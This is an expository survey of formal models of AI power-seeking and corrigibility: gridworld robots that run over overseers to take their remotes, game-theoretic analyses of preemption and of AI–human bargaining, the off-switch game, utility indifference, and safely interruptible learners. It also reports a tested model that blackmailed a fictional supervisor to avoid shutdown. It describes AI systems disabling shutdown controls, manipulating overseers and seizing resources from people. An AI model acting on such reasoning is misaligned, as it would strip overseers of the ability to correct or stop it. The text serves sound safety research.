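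An agent may therefore leave a region alone if gathering resources there uses more than it yields, if those resources wouldn't improve the agent's score elsewhere, or if the agent cares enough about the region's present state. An agent can take energy from both Earth and space, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject the common argument that a powerful AI would ignore Earth because space holds far more energy. The argument would hold only if stripping Earth used more resources than it yielded.

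Even an agent that cares about a region may not help the people who live there. In the toy "Bit Universe", each region is a row of 0s and 1s, and the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible. It can destroy a digit by burning it to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a digit. Suppose region h contains four intact digits and another region contains four 0s. If the agent is indifferent to h, it burns all four digits there and uses the energy to turn the other region's 0s into 1s. If it does value 1s in h, it leaves at most one 0 there and burns the others or turns them into 1s. Residents who wanted the pattern 0101 don't get it in either case, because that pattern needs two 0s.

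The theorems show only that the agent does something in the region that produces resources, which could be trade rather than removing anyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent to trade only while trade brings in more than force. That is a reasonable reading of the model, but it depends on how strong the residents are. The model also makes taking resources look easier than it is, because the agent can act everywhere at once and never has to choose between stripping Earth and doing something else. The agent also exists outside the regions, where nobody can attack it or switch it off, so its motive is to take resources and it has no need to defend itself.

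### Four robots and two overseers

A toy model on a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which simulated agents move, adds the defensive motive. Two overseers want exactly one box pushed onto a marked square. One holds a remote control that can switch off any robot, and the other holds one that can rewrite any robot's goal. A robot that runs over an overseer gets that overseer's remote. The following results come from reasoning through what different robots would do.

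| Robot's goal | Its reason to run over the overseers |
|---|---|
| Push as many boxes as possible onto the square | They would stop it after the first box |
| Keep boxes off the square | They might move boxes themselves or build robots that do |
| Push exactly one box, as the overseers want | They might switch it off before it finishes |
| Keep as many overseers safe as possible | Running over one might stop both from taking a fatal risk |

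The last robot is the most surprising, since it would kill one of the agents it exists to protect. But none of these robots behaves this way in every version of the board. The robot that shares the overseers' goal has no reason to attack if they understand the situation perfectly and it can count on them not to interfere. The one that wants to keep boxes off the square can ignore overseers who can't move boxes.

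The robots behave much more alike when all four share the board and the overseers sometimes press buttons at random. The first three then have reason to run over both overseers and take the remotes. The protector has reason to run over only one, and then to use the remote to switch off or reprogram the other robots. This illustrates well how a shared danger can lead agents with different goals to act similarly, but the board's designer put the danger there. The rules also give the robots no gentler way to get a remote than running over its holder.

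### Power when other agents have goals

In a project that Turner mentored, Stavrianos extended the definition of power to games with several players. A player's power is the best score it could expect against the others' current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. In *constant-sum* games, the players' scores always add up to the same total. Stavrianos proved that the players' powers in these games add up to at least that total, and equal it only at an *equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

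Chess between beginners shows why. A win scores 1 and a loss 0, ignoring draws. If both players blunder so badly that a perfect reply would beat either of them, both have power 1 and the sum is 2. As they improve, each loses the chance to exploit the other's mistakes. At equilibrium the sum is 1, and one player can have more power only if the other has less. This fits the idea that skilled agents compete harder over control, but Stavrianos assumed that the agents' interests were opposed.

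One agent can gain power at another's expense without any such opposition. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants in gridworlds with several people. Each assistant's objective was to increase one person's *empowerment*, a measure of how well someone can control their surroundings. In doing so, the assistants could significantly reduce another person's influence, even though nothing in their objective was hostile to that person.

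Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed what happens when two agents have goals drawn at random. Agent H represents a human and agent A a powerful AI that learns much faster. H first gets a random reward function and works out its best policy while A moves randomly. The researchers then freeze H's policy, give A a reward function of its own and let A work out its best policy against the frozen H. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions. H's power in a state s is

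POWER_H(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)],

where V_H is the total that H's frozen policy collects now that A is pursuing its own reward. They calculate A's power in the same way, except that A's policy is optimal for the situation it faces. H is stuck with habits that it formed before A had any goals.

If both agents always have the same reward function, their powers are identical in every state and so have a correlation of 1. H then benefits when A has more options. On a 3-by-3 board, H has slightly more power when A is in the centre and H is in a corner (0.921) than when they trade places (0.914), because only A can adapt to the other agent.

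With independent reward functions, the result reverses. H does best in the centre with A in a corner, and the correlation between their powers is about −0.5. When the researchers mixed the two cases, giving the agents the same rewards some of the time and independent rewards the rest, the correlation between powers reached zero only once the correlation between rewards was about 0.2. Unrelated goals weren't enough to avoid a conflict over positions, although the threshold depends on how they mixed the cases.

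The researchers then moved the agents to a 7-by-7 maze with 31 open squares, keeping their goals independent. For short-sighted agents, H's power was 0.680 in one state where A stood in a corridor, and 0.653 when A stood at a junction with more ways to go and H stayed where it was. They also tried a rule that stopped the agents from sharing a square, so that one could block the other. These were the correlations between the two agents' powers:

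| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The blocking rule made short-sighted agents slightly less opposed, because standing next to each other reduced both agents' power, but it made far-sighted agents more opposed. A's power was highest when H was in a dead-end corridor and A was close enough to trap it there. This advantage appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9, so a test with only short-sighted agents would have missed it.

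Trapping H is the nearest thing to removal in these experiments, since neither agent can destroy the other or switch it off. It also isn't clear that A would benefit from removing H. In most of the results, A's power hardly depended on where H was. In the corridor, A gained from being able to control where H went, which it couldn't do without H. H does better when A has fewer options, which is closer to a reason for removal, but H is the weaker agent.

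The way rewards are assigned matters even more. Each *pair* of positions has its own random reward, so when A moves one square, H faces a completely new set of rewards even if H stays still. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and the two could pass through each other, A's location would make no difference to H and the correlations in the table's first column would be zero. "Independent goals" here means that each agent's reward depends on where the other stands, but the two sets of rewards are unrelated. Two companies that want the same road to run through different towns have independent goals in this sense, while two robots working in separate rooms do not.

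Experiments in a 7-by-7 maze can show that unrelated goals are sometimes enough to set agents against each other, and the maze is small enough for us to see how. We can't infer from them how often this happens elsewhere. Harris and simonsdsuo call their evidence anecdotal and present only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They drew all rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, although real rewards are usually sparser, and in early tests A's behavior while H was learning had a fairly strong effect on the results.

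H's fixed policy may be the least realistic part. A person who saw A approaching the corridor entrance could leave before it closed or offer A something to stay away, and either response would change what A gained by going there.

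## Game theory: when removing a rival pays and when a bargain pays more

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. In its models, a rival that expects an attack can strike first, find allies or offer a deal. The terms in the removal inequality are then no longer fixed, because the agent's loss from removing a rival depends on whether the rival sees the attack coming, and its loss from sparing the rival depends on what the rival plans to do.

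### Contests for a prize

Economists use the word *contest* for situations such as lobbying, patent races and promotions, in which agents spend resources to win a prize and can't recover them whether they win or lose. In a Tullock contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, an agent's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If it spends x and all the agents together spend X, its expected payoff from a prize worth V is

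V × x/X − x.

Each agent raises its effort until one more unit would add only one unit of expected prize. With n equal agents, this happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n². Each wins one time in n, so it expects

V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n².

Suppose one agent can remove another at no cost, and the prize is worth 100.

| Agents in the contest | Payoff to each | Remover's gain from removing one rival |
|---|---|---|
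| 10 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 75 |

An agent gains a great deal by removing its only rival, because a sole contestant gets the prize for almost no effort, but it gains almost nothing by removing one of nine rivals. Every survivor gains exactly as much as the remover, before subtracting what the remover spends. If an agent in a three-way contest must spend 10 to remove a rival, it comes out 3.9 ahead by doing so, but 13.9 ahead if the other survivor does it instead.

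Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, credit the economist Kai Konrad with the argument that sabotage should be rarer in larger contests, because an agent that harms one rival also helps all the others. There is little evidence either way. In one laboratory experiment, the number of contestants made no difference to the amount of sabotage, but each act hurt every opponent at once, so no opponent shared the gain.

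The argument also assumes that an agent considers one removal at a time. Suppose there are ten agents and each removal uses up 5 units of the agent's payoff. Before subtracting those units, the first removal gains the agent only 0.23, so it looks like a loss. Removing all nine rivals uses up 45 units but raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 100, for a net gain of 54. Large numbers therefore give agents little protection against one that has an easy method of removing all the others, unless the others notice in time and respond.

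In 1989, the labour economist Edward Lazear studied sabotage between employees. A Microsoft engineer later described colleagues openly sabotaging one another's work under a review system that ranked them against each other. Lazear's most obvious remedy was to narrow the gap between what winners and losers get. In the Tullock contest that gap is V, so halving it halves every gain in the table, but it also halves the effort each agent puts into its own work. Lazear also suggested keeping contestants apart, since it's harder to interfere with somebody in another building.

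People seem to sabotage more when winning is worth more or when the penalties are lighter. After Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. Fielding extra defenders arguably isn't sabotage, but the fouls are better evidence of it. When judo officials changed the rules in 2009 so that a fighter's first offence carried no penalty, the number of offences rose. Nearly all the field studies that Chowdhury and Gürtler found come from sport, where referees record fouls, and a foul usually hinders an opponent without removing them.

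In laboratory experiments, too, larger prize gaps lead to more sabotage, but sabotage may occur even when there is no gap. In one experiment, everyone earned a fixed wage, yet some participants spent money to damage others' results once they could see how they ranked. An AI agent would care about rank in this way only if its objective rewarded rank or its training had instilled a similar motive.

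The strongest contestant is usually the main target, because whoever beats it has probably beaten everyone else. Strong players who expect this may hold back in the early rounds, as laboratory experiments have also found. An agent's modest performance among rivals may therefore be a poor guide to its ability. But if everyone except the last-placed contestant wins a prize, it makes more sense to attack the weakest. In *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues model two players and find that the more productive one doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be heavier when the players are closely matched.

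In the laboratory, the threat of retaliation discourages sabotage, provided the victim can identify the saboteur and will meet them again. But in another experiment, where people could retaliate against retaliation, the damage sometimes escalated until everyone was worse off.

### Striking first out of fear

In a contest, an agent removes a rival to get more of the prize. An agent may also strike a rival it would otherwise have left alone because it fears the rival is about to strike, which is called *preemption*. Suppose two agents must each decide whether to wait or strike without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one agent's payoffs, and the other's follow the same pattern.

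| | Other agent waits | Other agent strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Strike | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the other agent waits with probability q, the expected payoff is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) from waiting and 0.7q + 0.4(1 − q) from striking. Waiting is at least as good when q is 0.75 or more. An agent that is 70% sure the other will wait therefore does better by striking, even though both agents would prefer peace to any outcome of fighting.

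If peace is worth only 0.6, each agent does better by striking, whatever the other does. Both then strike and get 0.4 each, although they could have had 0.6 each. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Reassurance can help when peace is worth 0.8, but not when it is worth 0.6, because each agent would then strike even if it were certain that the other would wait.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up at war because each one's fear increases the other's, until a small initial chance of attack becomes a large one. This can happen. Suppose each agent knows how much it values peace, but knows only that the other's value is between 0.6 and 1, with every value equally likely. The other payoffs are unchanged.

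1. Agents that value peace at less than 0.7 always strike. That is a quarter of all possible agents.
2. So the chance that the other agent waits is at most 75%. At that chance, waiting makes sense only for agents that value peace at 0.8 or more, and the half below 0.8 all strike.
3. So the chance that the other agent waits is at most 50%. Waiting now makes sense only for an agent that values peace at 1, which means that practically everyone strikes.

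Both agents end up with 0.4, and even the most aggressive agent possible would have preferred peace. The process can stop before every agent strikes. If the value of peace lies between 0.695 and 1.095, only 1.25% of agents always strike, and the fear can stop growing once 6.25% of agents strike, which is still five times as many as would strike without the fear.

The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a small chance of meeting an agent that always arms is enough to make everyone arm. They also found that if this chance is small enough, exchanging messages beforehand can make an arms race very unlikely, even though nothing forces either side to be honest.

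Another remedy is to make a surprise attack less damaging. If the victim of a one-sided attack got 0.3 instead of 0.1, an agent that values peace at 0.8 would need to be only 50% sure that the other would hold back. If the victim got 0.4, the agent could safely wait whatever it believed about the other. Nuclear strategists favoured putting missiles in submarines and underground silos for this reason, since the missiles would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate. A program with a backup copy somewhere safe likewise loses less if it is attacked first.

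### Why bargains fail

A fight usually destroys something, so there should be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which humans and AI systems dispute some resources. War would destroy 20% of them, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war, and both would do better with any division that gives each more than that.

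Salib and Goldstein draw on the political scientist James Fearon's explanations of why wars happen even when such deals exist. One explanation is private information. Suppose each side has secret reasons to think it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56% of the original resources from war, and no division can give both sides that much. Honest disclosure would solve the problem, but each side has an incentive to exaggerate its strength. This is partly why Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems broad privacy rights, which would make it harder for people to judge how capable the systems were.

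In this example, a deal remains possible even if the two sides are somewhat too optimistic, as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 125%.

Fearon's other main answer is that the sides may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose agent A has a 50% chance of winning today but will have only a 20% chance next year, because B is growing stronger. Fighting now is worth 40 to A, and fighting next year is worth 16. B promises A 45 if A waits. Both would gain if B kept this promise, but next year B could offer only 17 and A would have to accept. If A foresees this, it attacks now.

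The commitment problem is harder to fix than the information problem, because A and B already agree on every fact. Even if B is sincere, it needs a way to bind its future self, such as handing over the 45 in advance, accepting a limit on its growth or giving a third party the power to enforce the deal. Shulman's proposal to promise an AI a share of the gains from cooperation has the same weakness, unless someone could make people keep the promise once the AI had given up its chance to attack.

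Agents that expect to deal with each other again have some reason to keep their word even without an enforcer, and Claude agents have reached truces in laboratory tests on shared computers. But an agent that permanently disables its partner no longer needs that partner's trust, though it might still need the trust of others who learn what it did.

### Three or more agents

When there are more than two agents, removing a dangerous rival can leave an agent worse off, even if the removal takes no resources and carries no risk. A three-way duel shows why. Player A hits its target one time in three, B hits two times in three, and C never misses. They take turns shooting in that order until only one is alive.

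A's best opening move is to shoot into the air. If A killed C, B would shoot next, with A as the only target. If A deliberately misses, B shoots at C, the greater threat, and A gets the next shot at whoever survives.

| | A's chance of surviving | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shoots into the air | 40% | 38% | 22% |

Shooting at C would cut A's chance to 31%. The worst shot is the most likely to survive and the perfect shot the least likely, which fits an observation that Chowdhury and Gürtler credit to the economist Martin Shubik, who studied such duels in 1954. The other two concentrate on the best shooter. But being the strongest is dangerous mainly when the others can act first. If C goes first, it kills B, A gets a single shot, and C survives two times in three.

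Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied agents that, unlike the duellists, can form alliances. In their model, a group can expel everyone else if it has more than half the total strength, and nobody can promise not to expel an ally later.

Suppose three agents have strengths 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the remaining pair would then have more than half of their combined strength and would expel the weaker. The weaker partner can foresee this, so it refuses to join. This is true of every possible pair, so all three agents stay.

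So the agents here stay at peace because they can't commit, the same problem that caused a war between A and B, but this peace is fragile. If the agent with strength 4 grows to 5, the two strongest agents are equal, so neither can expel the other and they can safely expel the weakest. If the agent with strength 5 grows to 8 instead, it is stronger than the other two together and expels them both.

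A very strong newcomer isn't safe either. Suppose an agent with strength 10 joins the original three. The three have a combined strength of 12, so they can expel it, and they can trust each other to stop there because they are stable by themselves. None of them could safely join the newcomer against the others, since it would outweigh any one or two allies.

These results depend on every agent knowing the others' strengths and looking several moves ahead. An agent with strength 3 that doesn't look far enough ahead might join the alliance and find out too late that this was a mistake. The model also assumes that the larger side always wins. If its attack can fail or do serious damage, even agents that could safely expel another may choose not to.

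### Salib and Goldstein's model of humans and AI systems

Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as capable as people and can carry out long plans. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum post responding to their article, describes the article as one of very few to formally model how humans and AGIs would interact.

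The model considers an AGI whose goals partly differ from its owner's and which has some chance of defeating humans but can't be sure of it. Under present law, the AGI is property. Its owner would rather replace it with a system that shares more of the owner's goals, which would prevent the AGI from achieving its own. Each side can either attack, trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. The AGI's payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff table.

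| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the preemption game in which peace was worth 0.6. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

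The numbers are illustrative, but the result depends on how they rank. If a lone attacker got 2,500 instead of 5,000, perhaps because the fighting destroyed more of what it wanted, mutual peace would also be an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible and choose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. Their argument that conflict is the default therefore depends on the case for those payoffs, but their remedy would also be useful in milder games.

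An apparently simple remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Owners could still make them work constantly for human purposes. In Salib and Goldstein's example, this right raises the payoff of an AI that obeys from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by attacking, which would give it 1,000, and humans still do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would give them 3,000.

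This arrangement can fail after a small change in the payoffs. Suppose humans get 3,999 from a lone attack instead of 5,000. They must transfer at least 1,000 to keep the AI from rebelling, which leaves them with at most 2,999. They would do better to leave the AI alone, but then it attacks. The arrangement also has a commitment problem, because people give something up by granting these rights and the AI has reason to expect that they will eventually take the rights away.

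Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the court along with the loser. But a court can enforce small bargains, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time. In the model, each bargain gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 bargains each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could get from a surprise attack.

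The 5,000 figure makes peace look safer than it is, because Salib and Goldstein treat it as an attacker's total payoff, as if attacking erased everything the attacker had already gained from trade. But one of their examples is an AI that wants to discover prime numbers, and attacking would not undo its earlier discoveries. If an attacker keeps its earlier gains, only future trade gives it a reason not to attack. In their simplified three-round version, each round of cooperation is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. After two rounds the AI has 8. Cooperating again would bring it to 12, while attacking would bring it to 18 if it kept the 8. An AI that knew when trade would end would have a strong reason to attack just before then.

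The result also depends on how patient the AI is. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and write that including it would generally mean only that more bargains were necessary. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each bargain counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/0.001 = 3,000, which is less than 5,000. To exceed 5,000, the discount has to be below 0.06% per bargain. An AI that trades thousands of times a day could easily meet that condition, while one that makes a few large deals a year might not.

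Even when trade is worth more than an attack, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If a lifetime of trade is worth T to each side, cooperating is the better choice only if the chance that the other side will cooperate is at least

1,000 / (T − 4,000).

At T = 5,001, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will cooperate. That threshold falls to 50% at 6,000 and about 17% at 10,000. Salib and Goldstein recognise this problem and suggest granting AI systems the rights early, while people could still profit from exploiting systems that lack them. Giving up that profit would be a costly signal that people intended to cooperate. This seems a sensible answer to mistrust, and it is more convincing than a promise that costs nothing.

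Some evidence also suggests that trade reduces violence between people. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Some of this link may run the other way, because peace also makes trade easier. In a randomised experiment, which avoids this problem, Israelis given the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But voters with shares face a very different decision from an AI deciding whether to disable its owner, and none of this evidence concerns a party that could easily destroy its trading partner.

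### When one side is much weaker

Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is much more capable than the other. Salib and Goldstein imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost work, so she hires the accountant.

An AI might hire people for the same reason. If computer chips are its scarcest resource, it could pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it values more. People don't need chips to live, but they do need energy, so if the AI is short of energy instead, keeping people alive uses up what it wants most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to take the world's power supply and let people starve.

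They also accept that trade wouldn't restrain an AI that could win while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from human work. They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for this to be true. They may be right about when bargaining stops altogether, but bargaining could fail to protect the weaker side much sooner. Suppose an AI has a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy 5% of the world's resources. By fighting, it can expect to end up with about 90% of the original resources, so people can't hope to keep more than about 10% in any deal. If they need 15% to survive, the AI would reject any deal that left them enough.

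Human work can let people keep more without making war attractive. If it adds 10 to an original total of 100, and the AI would lose that 10 by fighting, people could keep almost 20. So trade protects the weaker side only by as much as its work adds, and it may protect people less as AI systems learn to do more of that work cheaply.

The proposed rights could also speed up the shift in power. An AI allowed to own property can buy computing power and use it to become stronger. Salib and Goldstein argue that trade avoids the usual danger of a rising power because both sides gain from it. But A and B fought over relative strength, and both sides can grow richer while one falls behind. People who expected to fall behind might attack early. To slow the shift, Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own capabilities without human oversight and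 not investing in weapons.

Rivalry between AI systems may also protect humans, which a model that treats all humans as one player and all AI systems as another leaves out. In the coalition model, suppose two AI systems have strengths 5 and 4 and humans have strength 3. The weaker AI has a reason to keep humans around, because without them the stronger AI would remove it next. Humans lose this protection if the stronger AI grows to 8, more than the other two combined. They also lack it if the two AI systems can make binding commitments to each other, as identical copies with the same goal perhaps could.

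People can also try to ensure that an AI would lose a lot by attacking. Salib and Goldstein point out that a shutdown system needn't work every time to discourage an attack. An AI that expected people to use the system might still want to disable it first. "The Off-Switch Game" examines when an AI would leave its off switch alone.

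## Game theory with an off switch: when the constraint is an overseer

Unlike rivals who strike first because they expect the other side to harm them, a robot and its overseer may want exactly the same thing and disagree only about whether the robot should carry on. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this case with one human and one robot, whose objective is to do whatever is best for the human. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how good it would be. The human knows, but can't write a reward function that captures that knowledge.

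The robot moves first. It can act without giving the human a chance to stop it, which represents disabling the off switch in the model. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and letting the human allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
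|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a human who judges its actions perfectly, because that human stops it only when going ahead would have been worse. The robot gains by deferring whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. It would still have reason to protect itself from being switched off by a bolt of lightning, which would stop good and bad actions alike.

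Real overseers make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Acting at once is worth 2, so the robot prefers to defer only if e is below 0.4. This threshold equals the robot's own chance of being wrong, as it always does in this example when the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks the action is probably good. A robot that is 99% sure will therefore defer only to a human who errs less than 1% of the time. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by deferring to a human who never errs, and expects to lose by deferring to one who might.

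The size of the possible harm matters too. If the robot is 99% sure but a bad action would be worth −100, it will put up with an error rate of about 9%.

Overseers can also be better at catching bad actions than at recognising good ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for this by treating a mistaken human as a rational player who, for that one decision, wants the opposite of what is good for them. Deferring then beats acting at once when

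harm the human prevents > good the human blocks.

In the example, an overseer who catches every bad action prevents an expected loss of 4, while one who blocks every good action forfeits an expected gain of 6. The robot will therefore tolerate an overseer who blocks up to two-thirds of good actions, as long as that overseer catches every bad one. An overseer who allows everything is worth the same as no overseer.

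A robot can have a reason to bypass people even when its only objective is to do what is best for them, and sometimes it would be right to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident car would use the same reasoning to withhold the switch from an adult.

Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave a simulated robot a noisy signal of the human's preferences and varied how uncertain the robot remained. When it was more uncertain than the evidence justified, it had a stronger incentive to defer to the human but did less good, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

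The simple game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that a later version with private information showed that even a robot that shares the human's goals may resist shutdown. This makes sense because a robot that has noticed something the human missed will think a veto is more likely to be a mistake.

### When the robot's model is wrong

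The robot in the example defers because it gives the bad outcome a 40% chance. If a programming error sets that chance to zero, it behaves like the robot that is certain.

Carey (2017) works through such a game in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on a human preference it doesn't know. The two values are equally likely. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human says about their preferences, and it ignores an instruction to shut down as well. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other outcomes are worth at most 2, too little to offset this, so the human would do better not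 to use the robot.

If the robot's code forces it to obey a shutdown command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys. Nine robots in ten then earn 1 and the rest earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the command reaches the robot, and a faulty robot would have a reason to avoid receiving it if it could.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) had already made a similar objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagined an agent whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The agent might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would want to find out. It would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubts about the goal itself.

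Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic, arguing that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something has gone badly wrong, and that an agent that cares what people want has a further reason to comply. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in tests, including one that blackmailed a fictional supervisor who planned to shut it down. But Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from these tests about how agents would respond to a request to stop in order to prevent a catastrophe.

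Thorstad is probably right about an agent whose goals are roughly sound. Carey's faulty robot also receives the shutdown request, but its mistaken reward function leaves it with nothing to learn from the request. Carey's conclusion seems safer for designers, because people need a shutdown button most when the rest of the system has failed. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and a system that has no incentive to remove the module even if much else in the system is wrong.

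### Making an agent indifferent to its off switch

Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For an agent with a shutdown button, they set five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and it should have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. Any new agents it builds should obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

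Giving the agent a fixed reward for shutting down doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose it expects to score 70 if nobody presses the button. If the shutdown reward is 50, it will give up some points to make a press less likely. If the reward is 90, it will give up points to get someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. A reward of exactly 70 removes both motives, but only until the agent's expected score changes.

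Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested a way round this. Armstrong imagined a person sitting ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection, which would give the AI a reason to take control of the detonator or of the person holding it. Utility indifference removes that reason by compensating the agent for whatever it loses when it shuts down. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the compensation is

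expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

If the agent expects 70 points from continuing and 10 from shutting down, its compensation for shutting down is 60. If it comes to expect 500 from continuing, the compensation rises to 490. The agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up even one point to change the chance of a press.

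An agent compensated for being shut down won't give up any of its score to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey the button takes any extra effort, the agent will leave out the code for it. Compensation stops the agent from disabling the overseer's controls as a means to a higher score, but the agent may still disable them as a side effect of doing something else.

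The compensation also gives the agent a reason to have the button pressed when its luck is bad. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and 0 for tails. If it does nothing, it expects 5. But if it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent's expected score without a press is then 10, and the compensation raises its score after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore prefers this arrangement, although the coin still lands tails half the time. Similarly, if people tend to shut the agent down when it gets what it considers very good news, it has a reason to change how they behave.

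Soares and colleagues didn't think penalties for tampering would solve the problem, because the agent, like the drone, would still have a reason to look for a method the penalties don't cover.

Researchers have since proposed other designs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a way to modify a goal that meets all five conditions except the one about new agents, which an extension addresses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses several separate values and proves that they make an agent corrigible in a version of the off-switch game. The values are strictly ranked, so success at the task can't make up for a loss on a higher-ranked value. This avoids the building-site problem, but Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might waste enormous resources checking it repeatedly.

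*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) discusses the opposite approach, which is to make shutdown the AI's main goal. Such an AI has no reason to fight the person at the switch. But it might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure it shuts down.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

The agents discussed so far choose their actions based on a goal and a set of beliefs. An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid its overseer without knowing it has one.

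Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch more valuable boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. Suppose a completed trip outside is worth 1 and sorting for the same length of time is worth 0.6. The interruptions reduce the average value of a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to go out.

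Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if it eventually behaves as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one detail of the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate the value of each action in each state, and after every step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the *best* next action
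- Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action *actually taken*

When an operator interrupts, the action actually taken is the one the operator imposes. Sarsa includes its value in the estimate and Q-learning doesn't.

In Orseau and Armstrong's example, the discount factor γ is 0.5 and an agent can take a route that earns 1 per step or one that earns 0.9. Without interruptions, the better route is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the other is worth 1.8. The operator interrupts only on the better route, by forcing a step that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, the better route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to take the other route, where it is never interrupted. Q-learning still values the better route at 2 and keeps taking it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Sarsa also becomes safely interruptible if its update target uses an action the agent would have chosen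 without the interruption.

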